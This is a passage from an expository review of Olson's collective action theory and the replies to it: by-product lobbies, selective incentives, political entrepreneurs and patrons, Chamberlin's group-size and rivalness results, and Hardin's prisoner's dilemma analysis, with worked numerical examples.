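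Comparing two neighbouring states gets around part of this problem. In 1925 the Illinois Farm Bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, and by 1933 it had twice as many. In those years Illinois built up insurance companies and supply cooperatives controlled by the political organization. Some of the insurers sold only to members. The cooperatives sold to anyone but generally paid refunds on purchases only to members, and for many farmers the refunds were worth far more than the dues. Farm Bureaus in other states copied the arrangement, and national membership passed 1.5 million in the 1950s. Higher farm incomes probably contributed to the national growth too, but they cannot explain why Illinois pulled ahead of Iowa.

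Members who join for the insurance may not agree with the lobbying. Olson says that the Farm Bureau grew very rapidly in periods when polls and elections suggested its policies were least popular. He also thinks that leaders can keep their members while pursuing aims those members dislike, as long as the private benefits are good enough.

One farm group tried to do without such benefits. The National Farmers Organization advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car", and asked farmers to hold their produce off the market until prices rose, but its campaigns failed. Olson wrote that if it ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory. He was right to name such a result, but this case put his theory at little risk. A higher price is an exclusive good, so critics who think large groups can provide inclusive goods would also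 have expected the campaigns to fail.

### Why a rival does not take the members

An obvious weakness of the insurance example is that a rival could undercut the association by not lobbying. The association charges 48 for insurance that costs 40 to supply and spends the other 8 on lobbying, so the rival could charge 41. Members would switch to the rival and still benefit from whatever the lobby achieved, and the lobby would run out of money.

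Olson addressed this objection in a footnote. He agrees that in a perfectly competitive market, an organization with no special advantage would have no surplus to spend on lobbying. But few markets are perfectly competitive, and an organization's business and lobbying sides can help each other. For example, the lobby may win tax breaks for the business, and the lobby's good name may attract customers.

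Olson's own cases suggest that the advantage has to be substantial. A doctor could not get his colleagues' testimony from another supplier. Public money paid for the county agent, and the tax system favoured farm cooperatives. Competition hurt organizations that lacked or lost this kind of protection. Olson says that union insurance became much less useful for attracting members as private insurers multiplied and the government set up social security. By-product lobbies may therefore be common only where something keeps rivals out.

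Later economists built the surplus into formal models. Mayer (2002), in *On the Efficiency of By-Product Lobbying*, treats the association as a monopolist that sells private goods to its industry. The association raises money for lobbying more efficiently if it can charge members different prices, which it can do because it knows them well. *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By‐Product Firms* examines a market with many sellers whose products are similar but not identical, so that each can charge somewhat more than its costs. In this model, voluntary contributions fail completely in a large group. If some sellers spend their profits on the collective good, the amount of the good rises without limit as the population grows, but this result assumes that the number of such sellers grows in proportion to the population. The paper's example of a by-product organization is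 AARP, the American association for older people.

The economist George Stigler (1974) argues in *Free Riders and Collective Action* that many firms have a substantial incentive to join even without insurance or journals, because firms in the same industry often want different things. If steel firms lobby for a tariff, a company that makes only wire gains little from a tariff on sheet steel alone, so it may pay for a say in the campaign to have wire included. It may still pay less than its full share, which is why Stigler calls such firms cheap riders instead of free riders. His argument is stronger for industries, where firms differ a good deal, than for consumers who all want the same low price.

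### Who pays for the incentives

Even without a rival, somebody has to pay for the reward or carry out the punishment, and this benefits everyone who wants the collective good. Supplying selective incentives is therefore itself a collective good. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, concludes that such incentives cannot logically solve the problem as Olson states it, because if it were never rational to contribute to a collective good, it would never be rational to supply the incentives either.

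Some critics took this as a reason to dismiss selective incentives. Oliver's *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) argues that they went too far, because it can be much cheaper to induce others to contribute than to provide the good oneself. Suppose a shopkeeper would gain 30 if a park were cleaned up, and the job takes twenty people, each of whom would want at least 5 to do it. Hiring them would cost 100, more than he would gain. But if he spends 20 on a concert for the volunteers that is worth 6 to each of them, all twenty will come, and he will be 10 better off.

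The concert has jointness of supply. Oliver says organizers often prefer such rewards, for example a famous singer at a rally, because they do not know how many people will turn up.

Incentives can also form chains. In workplace charity drives, organizers reward business leaders with lunches and thank-you notices in newspapers, and the business leaders press their employees to give. Someone must still find it worthwhile to start the chain without being induced by others. Often that person is a leader who wants office or income, or an outside patron.

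### Rewards for a few, penalties for nearly everyone

Olson treats rewards and penalties as interchangeable, and they are in the recipient's calculation. Oliver showed that they differ greatly for the supplier, because rewards go to everyone who contributes and penalties to everyone who does not. If *k* people out of *n* contribute and it costs M to reward or punish one person, rewards cost M*k* and penalties cost M(*n* − *k*). The table uses a group of 100 and a cost of 5 per person.

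| Members who contribute | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of punishing the others |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 25 | 475 |
| **50** | 250 | 250 |
| **95** | 475 | 25 |

Rewards therefore take fewer resources when a few contributors are enough, as in lobbying or publishing a newsletter, while penalties take fewer when nearly everyone has to take part, as in a strike or a vaccination campaign. Both take substantial resources when about half the group is needed, so Oliver expects collective action on that scale to be hard to motivate.

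Rewards also give organizers a reason to seek fewer, larger contributors, because a gift ten times as large rarely requires a reward ten times as large. Printing donors' names in a newspaper rewards them only if the list is short. By-product organizations do not have this incentive because their members pay for the rewards themselves. The Illinois Farm Bureau, for example, did not lose money on each additional farmer it insured, so it had no reason to limit their number.

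Penalties have their own drawbacks. If a good needs contributions from only 90 per cent of the group and 95 per cent are contributing, enforcement isn't worthwhile. Once it stops, more people drop out, until the good is at risk and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Oliver sees this cycle in law enforcement and school vaccination. People also resent punishment, particularly if they can fairly say that their absence harmed nobody. A union that punishes a strikebreaker may lose him permanently, when its strength depends on numbers. Oliver thinks this is why groups that rely on penalties tend to develop strong ideologies, which reduce the need for punishment and make it seem legitimate.

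Laboratory evidence supports Oliver on near-unanimous action. In an apex game, one strong player needs only a single weak partner to win, while the weak players can win without him only if they all stand together. Each weak player is tempted to desert the others and join the strong one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma for the weak players, as Oliver (1984) points out in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives*. *Research*, a web page of abstracts on critical-mass theory, reports that in one such experiment the weak players formed their alliance 20 per cent of the time under ordinary rules and 62 per cent when a system of penalties was added. The penalty system was part of the experiment's design, so this is evidence that penalties work, but not that a group would set them up for itself.

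### Members who believe in the cause

People give many reasons for joining besides money and punishment. Oliver (2004), in *Collective action theory*, divides selective incentives into material, solidary and purposive ones. Material incentives are payments, goods and services, or the loss of them. Solidary incentives come from other people, such as their respect or the pleasure of their company. Purposive incentives are the feeling of having done the right thing. The political scientist James Q. Wilson and Peter Clark published this division in 1961, and Olson cites their article. Oliver credits the division to Wilson and mistakenly dates it after Olson's book.

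Olson agreed that guilt could work as a selective incentive, because only those who shirk would feel it, but he refused to use moral motives to explain any of his cases. He argued that nobody can prove why a person acted, so a theory that relied on moral motives might be untestable. He also thought he had enough other explanations, and that morality was an unlikely motive in groups openly seeking gains for themselves.

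Olson made the same point about charities. If we say that everyone who sends a small sum to a large national charity is buying a feeling of moral worth, no gift could ever be evidence against the theory, which he said would then be "no longer capable of empirical refutation".

According to Oliver's 1993 review, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp replied that researchers can avoid the danger because surveys can measure attitudes reliably. This is a good answer as long as they measure the attitude separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If they infer that a man felt a duty to give from the fact that he gave, they run into the problem Olson feared.

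Her review also covers surveys of this kind on issues such as nuclear weapons, union contracts and neighbourhood problems. People who feel more strongly about an issue are more likely to take part, though the surveys do not always separate active members from token ones. Participants are also more optimistic that their own effort will make a difference. In her 2004 notes, Oliver adds that many activists reject the free-rider argument and credit themselves with the effect the group would have if everyone acted as they do.

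These findings are awkward for the by-product theory, which implies that a member's views on the cause should have little to do with whether he joins. Most of them concern protest movements, which have little to sell, so they may not apply to the economic lobbies Olson was writing about. But Terry Moe (1980), in *The Organization of Interests*, surveyed members of farm and business associations in Minnesota and found that many valued the lobbying as well as the services, and believed their own dues made a difference to it. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what members do when the services stop. Still, Moe's explanation is simple and fits Olson's logic better than his conclusion, since a member who overestimates his influence has a reason to pay for lobbying even if the association offers him nothing else.

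## 1966 to 1983: political entrepreneurs and patrons

Somebody has to think of a selective incentive and pay for it before the first member joins. Between 1966 and 1971, several writers argued that a person they called a political entrepreneur might do this, taking on the work and expense of organizing a group in return for office, income, influence or another personal gain. Some of them thought he could secure the group's collective good even without selective incentives. Olson traces the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose entrepreneur was a businessman who pioneered in making or selling private goods. The political entrepreneur's job is harder because he can't withhold a collective good from people who don't pay him.

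### Votes, dues and contributions

The economist Richard Wagner (1966), in *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, reviewed Olson's book favourably but thought it paid too little attention to the institutions through which people deal with one another, such as elections. A politician who wants votes may propose laws that help consumers or farm labourers even if neither group has a lobby, and the members need only contribute their votes. This works less well if each member has little at stake. A shopper who would save a few dollars from the repeal of a tariff has hardly any reason to find out who voted for it, while the producers who lose the tariff will certainly know.

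The political scientist Robert Salisbury (1969) called his version an exchange theory. An organizer invests time and money in a set of benefits and offers them to dues-paying members. If enough people think the benefits are worth the dues, the organizer has a job and the group survives. The organizer may spend any money left over on lobbying, among other things. According to the political scientist Paul Sabatier, Salisbury saw such organizers as critical to a group's survival but followed Olson in seeing material self-interest as their main motive.

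In *Political Leadership and Collective Goods*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young (1971) proposed that groups get goods such as defence, clean air and highways from leaders who seek a profit. In their theory, a leader collects resources by any means he can, including donations, taxes and extortion, and spends some of them on the good. He supplies it if he collects more than the good and the collection cost together. Because the position is profitable, rivals compete for it.

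In Salisbury's account, members pay for benefits that only members get. Frohlich and his colleagues posed the more serious challenge to Olson by allowing that members may also contribute to the collective good itself if they expect enough others to do the same.

### How an organizer could make it pay

Suppose twenty growers in a valley want a flood barrier that costs 100, is worth 10 to each of them, and is useless unless finished. No grower will pay 100 for a benefit of 10, and one who contributes 6 alone gets nothing. He gains by contributing 6 only if that raises the chance that the barrier gets built by more than 60 percentage points.

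An organizer can change what a grower expects. The organizer asks each grower for 6 and promises to return the money unless all twenty pay. A grower who hears that the other nineteen have pledged believes that the barrier depends on his own 6. He gains 4 if he pays and nothing if he refuses. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had made the general point in a 1970 article that what a member is willing to give depends on what he expects others to give. But too much confidence in the others is as bad as too little, since a grower who thinks the barrier will be built without him has no reason to pay.

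The organizer also makes it cheaper to reach an agreement. If each of the twenty growers had to talk to every other, there would be 190 conversations, but one organizer needs only twenty visits. If those visits cost him 8 in all, his total outlay is 108, and his gain depends on how many growers pay.

| Growers who pay | He collects | He spends | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 120 | 108 | 12 |
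| **18** | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| **17** | 102 | 108 | −6 |
| **16** | 96, which he returns | 8, with no barrier | −8 |

But once the organizer has spent the 8 on visits, he does better to build with seventeen payers than to give up, because he loses 6 instead of 8. Growers who work this out know that he won't keep his promise to cancel, and that up to three of them can refuse safely. If three do, he would have been better off not starting. He needs to make the promise believable, perhaps by letting a bank hold the money on fixed terms. Growers might also believe him if he hopes to organize the next valley too and so has a reputation to protect.

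Salisbury's organizer doesn't have this problem, because nobody gets the private benefit without paying. The association that charges 48 for insurance costing 40 keeps 8 from each member, so an organizer who spends 3,000 on an office and leaflets recovers it once 375 people have joined. With 1,000 members, he has 5,000 left for his salary, lobbying or both.

Some evidence suggests that leaders can raise other people's contributions. Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran an experiment in 52 communities in rural Bolivia, where people pooled money for environmental teaching materials in local schools. Contributions rose when elected local authorities led by example. People gave more when asked to lead than they gave in private, and a large gift from a leader raised what others gave. The experiment doesn't show why others gave more. They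 may have expected more people to give, or wanted the leader's good opinion. The communities were small and the sums modest, so the result is weak evidence about a latent group.

### What Olson accepted in 1971

Olson replied in an appendix to the 1971 edition of his book. He wrote that the new literature contained logical errors and invalid conclusions, the most significant of them in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's article. He didn't say what they were, and he took part of the blame because he had commented on the article before publication. Even so, he thought the idea of the entrepreneur was useful.

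Olson accepted the idea of the political entrepreneur most readily for small groups. In 1965 he had argued that bargaining would not change the outcome much. Now he said that if bargaining cost nothing, members of a small group would have reason to continue until they reached the best amount of the good. In practice, each may hold out for better terms, or threaten never to take part and then have to carry out the threat to stay credible. Meanwhile the group loses something every day, and the best amount may change before its members agree. A leader whom the members trust or fear, or who is good at guessing who is bluffing, can spare them much of this delay and loss.

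In the example of the three towns that wanted flood-warning stations, the entrepreneur's fee could come from the gain from buying more stations. The towns bought five, which left them 260 better off in total, but eight would have left them 296 better off. An entrepreneur could negotiate the proportional shares and the compensation for the two smaller towns, and keep part of the extra 36 while still leaving all three towns better off. Olson thought that such gains, and the pleasure some people take in leading, often produce an ample supply of entrepreneurs, though any of them may fail to find terms that everybody accepts.

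Olson conceded much less for latent groups. He argued that an entrepreneur in such a group cannot get the best amount of the good through voluntary cost-sharing, and normally cannot get any, because members have the same reason not to pay, whoever collects the money. Entrepreneurs will keep trying because the gains from organizing a large group are often enormous, but those who succeed will have to find or invent other reasons for members to pay, which makes the successful entrepreneur "above all an innovator with selective incentives".

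Salisbury's organizer fits easily into this account. Olson also agreed with Wagner that an unorganized group can win something at the polls, but he took the amount of special-interest legislation as a sign that organized groups do better.

Olson's earlier answer about pledges still holds for contributions to the good itself in a valley of 20,000 growers where the barrier costs a thousand times as much, since no single grower's 6 is likely to decide whether it is built. But if the barrier costs 100 for 20,000 growers, just as it does for twenty, the organizer needs to call on only a few of them, an idea that the critical-mass theorists later developed. Olson's only exception, in his footnote 68, was a good so cheap that one member would buy it. He wrote that he might be wrong, but that such cases seemed too rare to be worth mentioning.

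### Whether members can hold the organizer to his promise

Oliver asked who would pay for selective incentives. An entrepreneur will, if he personally gains more than he spends. In that case he solves the problem, and nobody has to act against their own interest.

But the organizer wants the money, not the barrier, so he might put up a poor one and pocket the difference. Someone has to inspect the work to stop him, and whoever does bears the cost while all twenty growers benefit. This is another free-rider problem, though often a smaller one. If a bad barrier would cost each grower 3 and an inspection costs 2, any one of them would gain by inspecting it alone.

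Randall Calvert's *Leadership and Its Basis in Problems of Social Coordination* (1992) explains why members may put up with a leader who doesn't fully serve the group's goals. Groups accept a leader because they keep meeting new situations in which they have to coordinate, and working out an answer each time is especially hard without a leader. Because members need him, he has some discretion to depart from their goals.

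A competitor offering the same barrier for 5.50 a head would limit how much the organizer can take. But if competition splits the growers, with ten pledging to each organizer, neither collects enough to build anything.

Competition is still weaker if members join for a private benefit, because they may stay even if they dislike the lobbying, as Olson said of the Farm Bureau. Members therefore have very little control over what Salisbury's organizer does with the surplus, though their exchange with him keeps him in business.

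### Start-up money from patrons

An organizer who needs 375 members to recover his 3,000 must first find the 3,000. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) asked American associations where their start-up money had come from. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations that were open to members and concerned with public policy, leaving out trade unions and individual companies. Of these, 564 gave usable answers, or 62 per cent, although the article gives the response rate as 64.8 per cent.

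He sorted the associations by who belongs to them. Trade associations are typical of the profit sector, and bodies such as the National Association of Counties are typical of the nonprofit sector. Citizen groups, such as Common Cause, are open to anyone, whatever their occupation. The last two columns give the average share of a group's revenue in 1980.

| Type of group | Number | Got outside money to start | Revenue from dues, publications and conferences | Revenue from outside gifts and grants |
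|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit sector** | 179 | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| **Mixed** | 67 | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| **Nonprofit sector** | 201 | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| **Citizen groups** | 117 | 89% | 47% | 43% |

Walker argues that firms in a small, close-knit industry can start an association on a tiny budget and run it for years without professional staff. A citizen group needs a fairly large staff from the beginning because its potential members are numerous and mostly strangers. This agrees with Olson's claim that large groups cost more to organize, but Olson had not foreseen how many citizen groups would form anyway. Half of those in the survey had begun since 1960.

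Selective incentives don't explain this growth. AARP did attract people with insurance, travel and discounts, and its membership, combined with that of its sister organization for retired teachers, grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. But only about 15 per cent of the citizen groups offered insurance, and on average they got about 1 per cent of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services to individuals.

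Private individuals were the most willing to back new groups. They helped start 68 per cent of the citizen groups founded after 1945, while foundations helped start 39 per cent and government agencies 10 per cent. Of the groups with government support, 70 per cent received it only after they were running. Government was more active in the nonprofit sector, where it helped start 31 per cent of the groups founded after 1945, up from 11 per cent of the older ones. Groups often formed after legislation in their field. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in the survey appeared after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare.

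Walker questionably counts gifts from individuals as money from outside the group. A rich person who gives to an environmental group because she wants clean air belongs to the interest group as Olson defines it, and her gift fits his prediction that a member with a large stake will pay most of the bill. Without individual gifts, the outside share of citizen groups' revenue falls from 43 per cent to 26. But Walker also misses some patronage in the profit sector, where employers often pay their staff's dues and big firms pay far more than small ones. Members of the United States Chamber of Commerce paid about $265 on average in 1981, but a handful of corporations paid more than $75,000.

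A patron can also withdraw its support. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student organization, grew from about 150 activists in 1962 to over 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966. Its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. When the students' politics became too extreme for the union, it stopped paying, and by Walker's account the group's staff and central office collapsed almost at once. Groups that received government money were more likely to want more government; 46 per cent did, against 21 per cent of other groups. Walker thinks agencies choose groups that already agree with them, but groups may also adjust their views to please their funders, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

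Walker's survey covers only groups that still existed in 1980, which is its most serious weakness and one he acknowledges when he discusses the growth in the number of groups. The survey can't show that patrons determined which groups survived, because nobody knows how many of the failed groups also had patrons. Walker says that most groups from the civil rights and peace movements that lacked adequate patronage had disappeared, but he gives no count.

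John Mark Hansen (1985), in *The political economy of group membership*, also concluded that groups depend on outside subsidies at the start. Firms and the government subsidized producers' groups, especially during the First World War, and foundations later subsidized consumer and environmental groups. Protest movements fit this pattern less well. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) studied foundation grants to the black civil rights movement and found that most of the money came in response to protest already under way.

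## 1971 to 1982: the reply that the type of good decides

Olson's condition for one member to pay for everyone, F<sub>i</sub> > C/V<sub>g</sub>, requires only that this member's own gain exceed the cost. Group size can therefore matter only if new members reduce that gain or raise the cost.

Newcomers reduce each member's gain when the members divide a fixed benefit. They leave it unchanged in the case that Olson called trivial in footnote 68, where the good costs 15 and is worth 20 to each member however many join. A rising cost can deter a member from buying the good just as a shrinking gain can. If everyone gains 20 but the good costs 3 for each person who enjoys it, a member will buy it for a group of six, at a cost of 18, but not for a group of seven, at a cost of 21.

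In the 1970s Olson's critics based their main objection on his exception, arguing that most of the goods people lobby for are closer to the case in footnote 68 than to the case in which members divide a fixed sum.

### The total rises while its share of the best amount falls

Olson had claimed that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a good and that they also get a smaller total amount of it. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed only the second claim. He kept Olson's framework, in which each member decides how much to give on the assumption that the others will not change their gifts in response. Chamberlin pointed out that this describes what each member believes, and that the others do adjust. The assumption applies to groups of any size, so it leaves out the watching and bargaining that Olson thought decided what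 happens in intermediate groups.

If the other members give 30 between them, a member who would have bought at least that much himself is in the same position as if his income had risen by 30. People usually spend some of any extra income on each of the things they want, so he will cut his own gift by less than 30, and the total will rise. Chamberlin calls this the income effect. Olson left it out in 1965, which amounts to assuming that the member cuts his gift by exactly 30.

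In one example, each person has an income of 100 and a payoff of √(*x*G), where *x* is what he spends on himself and G is the total that everyone gives to the good. Each person wants G to equal half the sum of his income and the others' gifts. Someone on his own gives 50. If a second person arrives while he is giving 50, she wants a total of 75 and gives 25. The first person then wants a total of only 62.50 and cuts his gift to 37.50. They keep adjusting until each gives about 33, for a total of about 67.

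With *n* equal people, the others give (*n* − 1)G/*n*, so each person wants

G = ½[100 + (*n* − 1)G/*n*]

and solving for G gives 100*n*/(*n* + 1). The best amount is 50*n*, because everyone would be best off if each gave half of his income.

| Members | Each gives | Total | Best amount | Share of best amount | Payoff to each | Payoff at the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
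| **10** | 9 | 91 | 500 | 18% | 91 | 158 |
| **100** | 1 | 99 | 5,000 | 2% | 99 | 500 |

As Olson said, each person gives less as the group grows, and the group falls further short of what it could achieve. Yet the total contribution nearly doubles, and a member of the group of a hundred is better off than a member of the group of ten. Whether the larger group has done worse depends on whether it is compared with the smaller group or with what it could have achieved.

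McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision*, analysed the same question for a good with complete jointness of supply, and also assumed that each person takes the others' gifts as fixed. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision*, explain why the total levels off. Each person would give nothing if others supplied a certain amount of the good. In the example that amount is 100, because someone with an income of 100 who receives 100 of the good for free already has as much as he wants. As more people join, the total approaches that amount and each gift approaches zero.

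The result depends on people wanting more of the good, and of everything else, as they get richer. If they wanted less of the good, the total would fall as the group grew. Chamberlin also set aside goods that people value so highly that they would not give less when others gave. A group would then put either all its resources into the good or an amount in direct proportion to its size, and he thought both highly unlikely.

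Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision*, showed that the total in McGuire's model also rises with the number of people when their preferences differ, under an assumption about preferences that he considered reasonable. A newcomer may still add nothing. If two people with incomes of 100 each together provide 67, a third person with the same tastes and an income of 67 or less gives nothing, and the total stays at 67. If the newcomer's income is 200, he gives 100 and the other two stop giving.

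The same model qualifies Olson's view that inequality helps a group. If one of the two original people gives 20 of her income to the other, they have 80 and 120, both still contribute, and the total stays at 67. If she gives 40, she stops contributing, and the other, who now has 140, contributes 70 alone. Inequality raises the total here only when it is large enough to turn a contributor into a free rider.

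### How rivalness changes the result

Chamberlin's other effect is congestion. When newcomers crowd the good, a given contribution benefits the contributor less. He concluded that the amount provided rises with group size for inclusive goods, because of the income effect, and falls for exclusive goods, because of congestion.

To isolate the effect of congestion, suppose each person's payoff is *x* + 20√(G/*n*<sup>*r*</sup>), and incomes are large enough not to matter. Here *r* measures rivalness. When *r* is 0, everyone enjoys all of G, and when it is 1, the members divide G equally. One more unit of the good costs 1 and is worth 10/√(G*n*<sup>*r*</sup>) to the person who pays for it. People stop giving when that value falls to 1, so the total G is 100/*n*<sup>*r*</sup>.

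| Members | Total if *r* = 0 | Total if *r* = ½ | Total if *r* = 1 | Share of best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| **10** | 100 | 32 | 10 | 1% |
| **100** | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01% |

This example has no income effect, because a person's demand for the good does not depend on his income. Olson made the same assumption. Even so, the total falls only if the good is rival, meaning that newcomers crowd it, and it falls faster the more they crowd it.

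The last column applies to all three kinds of good. The best amount is 100*n*<sup>2−*r*</sup>, and the group gets 1/*n*² of it whatever the value of *r*. Rivalness therefore has no effect on how far this group falls short, so showing that a good has no rivalness does not refute Olson's claim about the shortfall.

Both effects can operate at once. If the good in the first example has a rivalness of 0.1, so that the payoff is √(*x*G/*n*<sup>0.1</sup>), members give what they gave before, because the crowding reduces the value of every choice in the same proportion. A person alone enjoys 50 units, while each member enjoys 72 in a group of ten and 62 in a group of a hundred. The amount each person enjoys peaks at nine members, because beyond that size the crowding from another member outweighs the extra gifts.

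This example also shows that Chamberlin's rule for exclusive goods depends on whether one counts the total given or the amount each member enjoys. If the good were fully rival, a hundred people would still give 99 in total, but each would enjoy only 1 unit. Rivalry reduces the amount each member enjoys both here and in the table above, but it reduces the total given only in the table.

Oliver and Marwell describe two purchases that show the difference in practice. One is of computer terminals that all members of a university department must share. Oliver and Marwell calculate that if a terminal costs $500, a self-interested buyer would have to value full access at $5,000 in a department of ten and at $50,000 in a department of a hundred. These figures assume that ten people need ten terminals. Oliver and Marwell also say that five would be enough, but the tenfold difference is the same either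 way. The other purchase was software licensed for the whole computer, which they bought for their own research and let everyone use because sharing it cost them nothing.

Chamberlin assumed that a person can buy any amount of the good, however small, and so ignored fixed costs. If the first 200 spent on a flood barrier achieves nothing, nobody with an income of 100 can start it alone, whether the valley has ten people or ten thousand. Chamberlin acknowledged this, but argued that such a group fails because of the fixed cost, not its size. He also acknowledged that large groups might want different goods from small ones, and so get an adequate amount less often. This is close to Olson's guess that large groups want expensive goods. Chamberlin wrote that there was no empirical evidence on this possibility and that it deserved further thought.

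### Hardin's game and the smallest group that gains

Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, argued that Olson's problem is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Schofield (1985) gives a simple version of the game in *Anarchy, Altruism and Cooperation*, a review of Hardin's later book and three others.

Suppose each of ten people can contribute 1 or nothing, and each contribution produces a benefit of 0.3 for every member. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, so he loses 0.7 whatever the others do. But if all ten contribute, each receives 3 and is 2 better off than if nobody had contributed.

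Hardin concluded that intermediate and latent groups do not differ logically, because members of both do better by not contributing. The difference is statistical, and he used prisoner's dilemma experiments to suggest how it might arise. His conclusion holds for a game that people play once, where nobody has a chance to respond to what others do. Olson, however, expected members of an intermediate group to notice and respond when someone stops contributing.

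Part of the group can still gain by cooperating. If four of the ten members contribute 1 each, each of the four receives 1.20, but if only three contribute, each receives 0.90. Hardin's *Collective Action* (1982) uses *k* for the size of this efficacious subgroup. Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, quotes his definition of the subgroup as one that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from the rest. In this example *k* is 4. A group is privileged if its *k* is 1.

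The effect of group size on *k* depends on whether the 0.3 shrinks as more people join. If a contribution still produces 3 in total and a thousand people divide it, each gets 0.003, and *k* rises from 4 to 334. If each of the thousand still gets 0.3, *k* remains 4. According to Wikisum, Hardin thought that Olson had mixed two ways of sorting groups, by whether some member would gain by contributing alone and by how many members there are. Large groups are often latent, meaning that no member would gain by contributing alone, but this does not follow from their size.

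Hardin expected political action to have a small *k*, because a lobby pays for the campaign and somebody else pays for the result. Schofield reports Hardin's example of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. Pollution control in the United States cost about $23 billion, and Hardin reckoned that a dollar spent on politics might buy more than $2,000 worth of it, which implies a total political outlay of less than $12 million. The ratio favors lobbying, since it treats the cost of pollution control as its value and credits the campaigners with all of it. Even if the ratio is a hundred times too high, each dollar would still buy $20 worth of pollution control.

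A small *k* does not guarantee that anyone contributes. Once four of the thousand have contributed, each of the other 996 receives 1.20 and pays nothing, while the four are left with 0.20 each, so everybody would prefer to be one of the 996. In a group of only four, nobody could rely on another member to contribute instead. Hardin showed that a larger group needn't find more contributors than a small one, but it may be less obvious in a larger group who should contribute. Later writers addressed this by letting members differ in their interest in the good and in their resources.

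The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the subgroup also has trouble keeping its members. They may resent the free riders, but they cannot punish them by withholding the good without hurting themselves. If five people contribute, each gains 0.50. If one of them leaves, the other four still gain 0.20 each, so they carry on, and the one who left gets 1.20. If one of those four then left, the arrangement would end, because three contributors lose money, and he would get nothing instead of 0.20. The subgroup therefore shrinks to four, its smallest workable size, and stays there. If all thousand had contributed, each would have gained 299, so here too the group gets some of the good but far less than it could.

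Schofield compares the free rider to a bank robber in a frontier town. Sending a posse after him may cost more than he stole, but the town could gain by committing in advance to the chase, because other robbers would expect to be chased too. Similarly, a subgroup that could commit to stopping whenever someone left would keep its fifth and sixth members, but it would need a way to make that threat believable when the time came to carry it out.

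Hardin's 1971 article offered another solution, which is why he called the game "agreeable". He proved that universal payment would win a majority vote against any other outcome that could realistically occur. In a group of ten, each member gains 2 if everyone pays. A free rider gains more only if at least seven others pay, so at most three people would vote for such an outcome.

The restriction to realistic outcomes is necessary. If a contribution were worth only 0.15 to each member, everyone would gain 0.50 if all paid. If only four paid, the six free riders would gain 0.60 each and would outvote them. But the four would lose 0.40 each and would refuse to pay, so this outcome could not last without force. Hardin's theorem fits the overwhelming votes for the union shop after 1947. Both have the same limitation as answers to Olson, since a vote changes what members do only if someone can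 enforce it.

### Whether Olson's claim is tautological or false

Oliver and Marwell write that critics have shown Olson's argument about size to be "either tautological or wrong", and refer readers to Hardin's book for the most thorough treatment. The argument is tautological if "large" means latent, since latent groups fail almost by definition. If "large" means having many members, the argument is false for any good whose cost and value to each person do not change when others join.

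The charge is a little hasty, because Olson's guess that large groups want expensive goods isn't a tautology, and algebra can't refute it. The algebra does show that the guess is about cost. Oliver and Marwell conclude that providing expensive collective goods poses a real dilemma, but that it comes from the expense and not from the number of people who share the goods. Testing whether size also matters would require comparing large and small groups that want the same good at the same cost.

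The critics' argument also depends on a guess that few of the collective goods people seek are rival. Oliver and Marwell note that most rival goods are also easy to withhold from people who do not pay, and they had to invent a university regulation to make the terminals in their example a collective good. The argument is persuasive for laws and lobbying, but less so for prices, fishing grounds and crowded roads, where exclusion can be hard and each newcomer takes something from the rest.

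### Conditional cooperation

In a game that people play only once, contributors cannot respond to a free rider. The political scientist Michael Taylor showed in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) that if the same people play repeatedly, a member can contribute as long as enough of the others do, and stop when they stop. Hardin drew on Taylor's analysis in his 1982 book.

Suppose all ten members of the group above follow the rule of contributing only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Each gains 2 per round. Someone who stops gets 2.70 once and nothing afterwards, so he gains by continuing if he values the next round at 26 per cent or more of the current one. If only four people follow the rule among themselves and the other six never contribute, each of the four gains 0.20 per round and could get 0.90 by stopping. Each must then value the next round at 78 per cent or more of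 the current one to keep contributing. Cooperation can therefore survive free riders, but the contributors must value future rounds more.

In theory, a thousand members could sustain cooperation this way more easily than ten if each contribution still produced 0.3 for everyone, because each member would lose 299 per round if cooperation ended. But all of them would have to find out that one person had stopped contributing, and the other 999 would have to give up a large benefit to punish him. One mistake would also end the arrangement. Hardin accepted that members need a good deal of information to police one another, and thought small groups could get it.

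Hardin argued that large groups can cooperate through smaller, overlapping ones. For example, a thousand farmers may share an irrigation canal, with each responsible for clearing his own stretch. No farmer can inspect the whole canal, but each can see whether the five farmers upstream and the five downstream are clearing their stretches. He also lends them tools and helps them at harvest, and he can stop if they neglect their work. Since each farmer has a slightly different set of neighbours, the pressure to keep the canal clear reaches its whole length without a supervisor.

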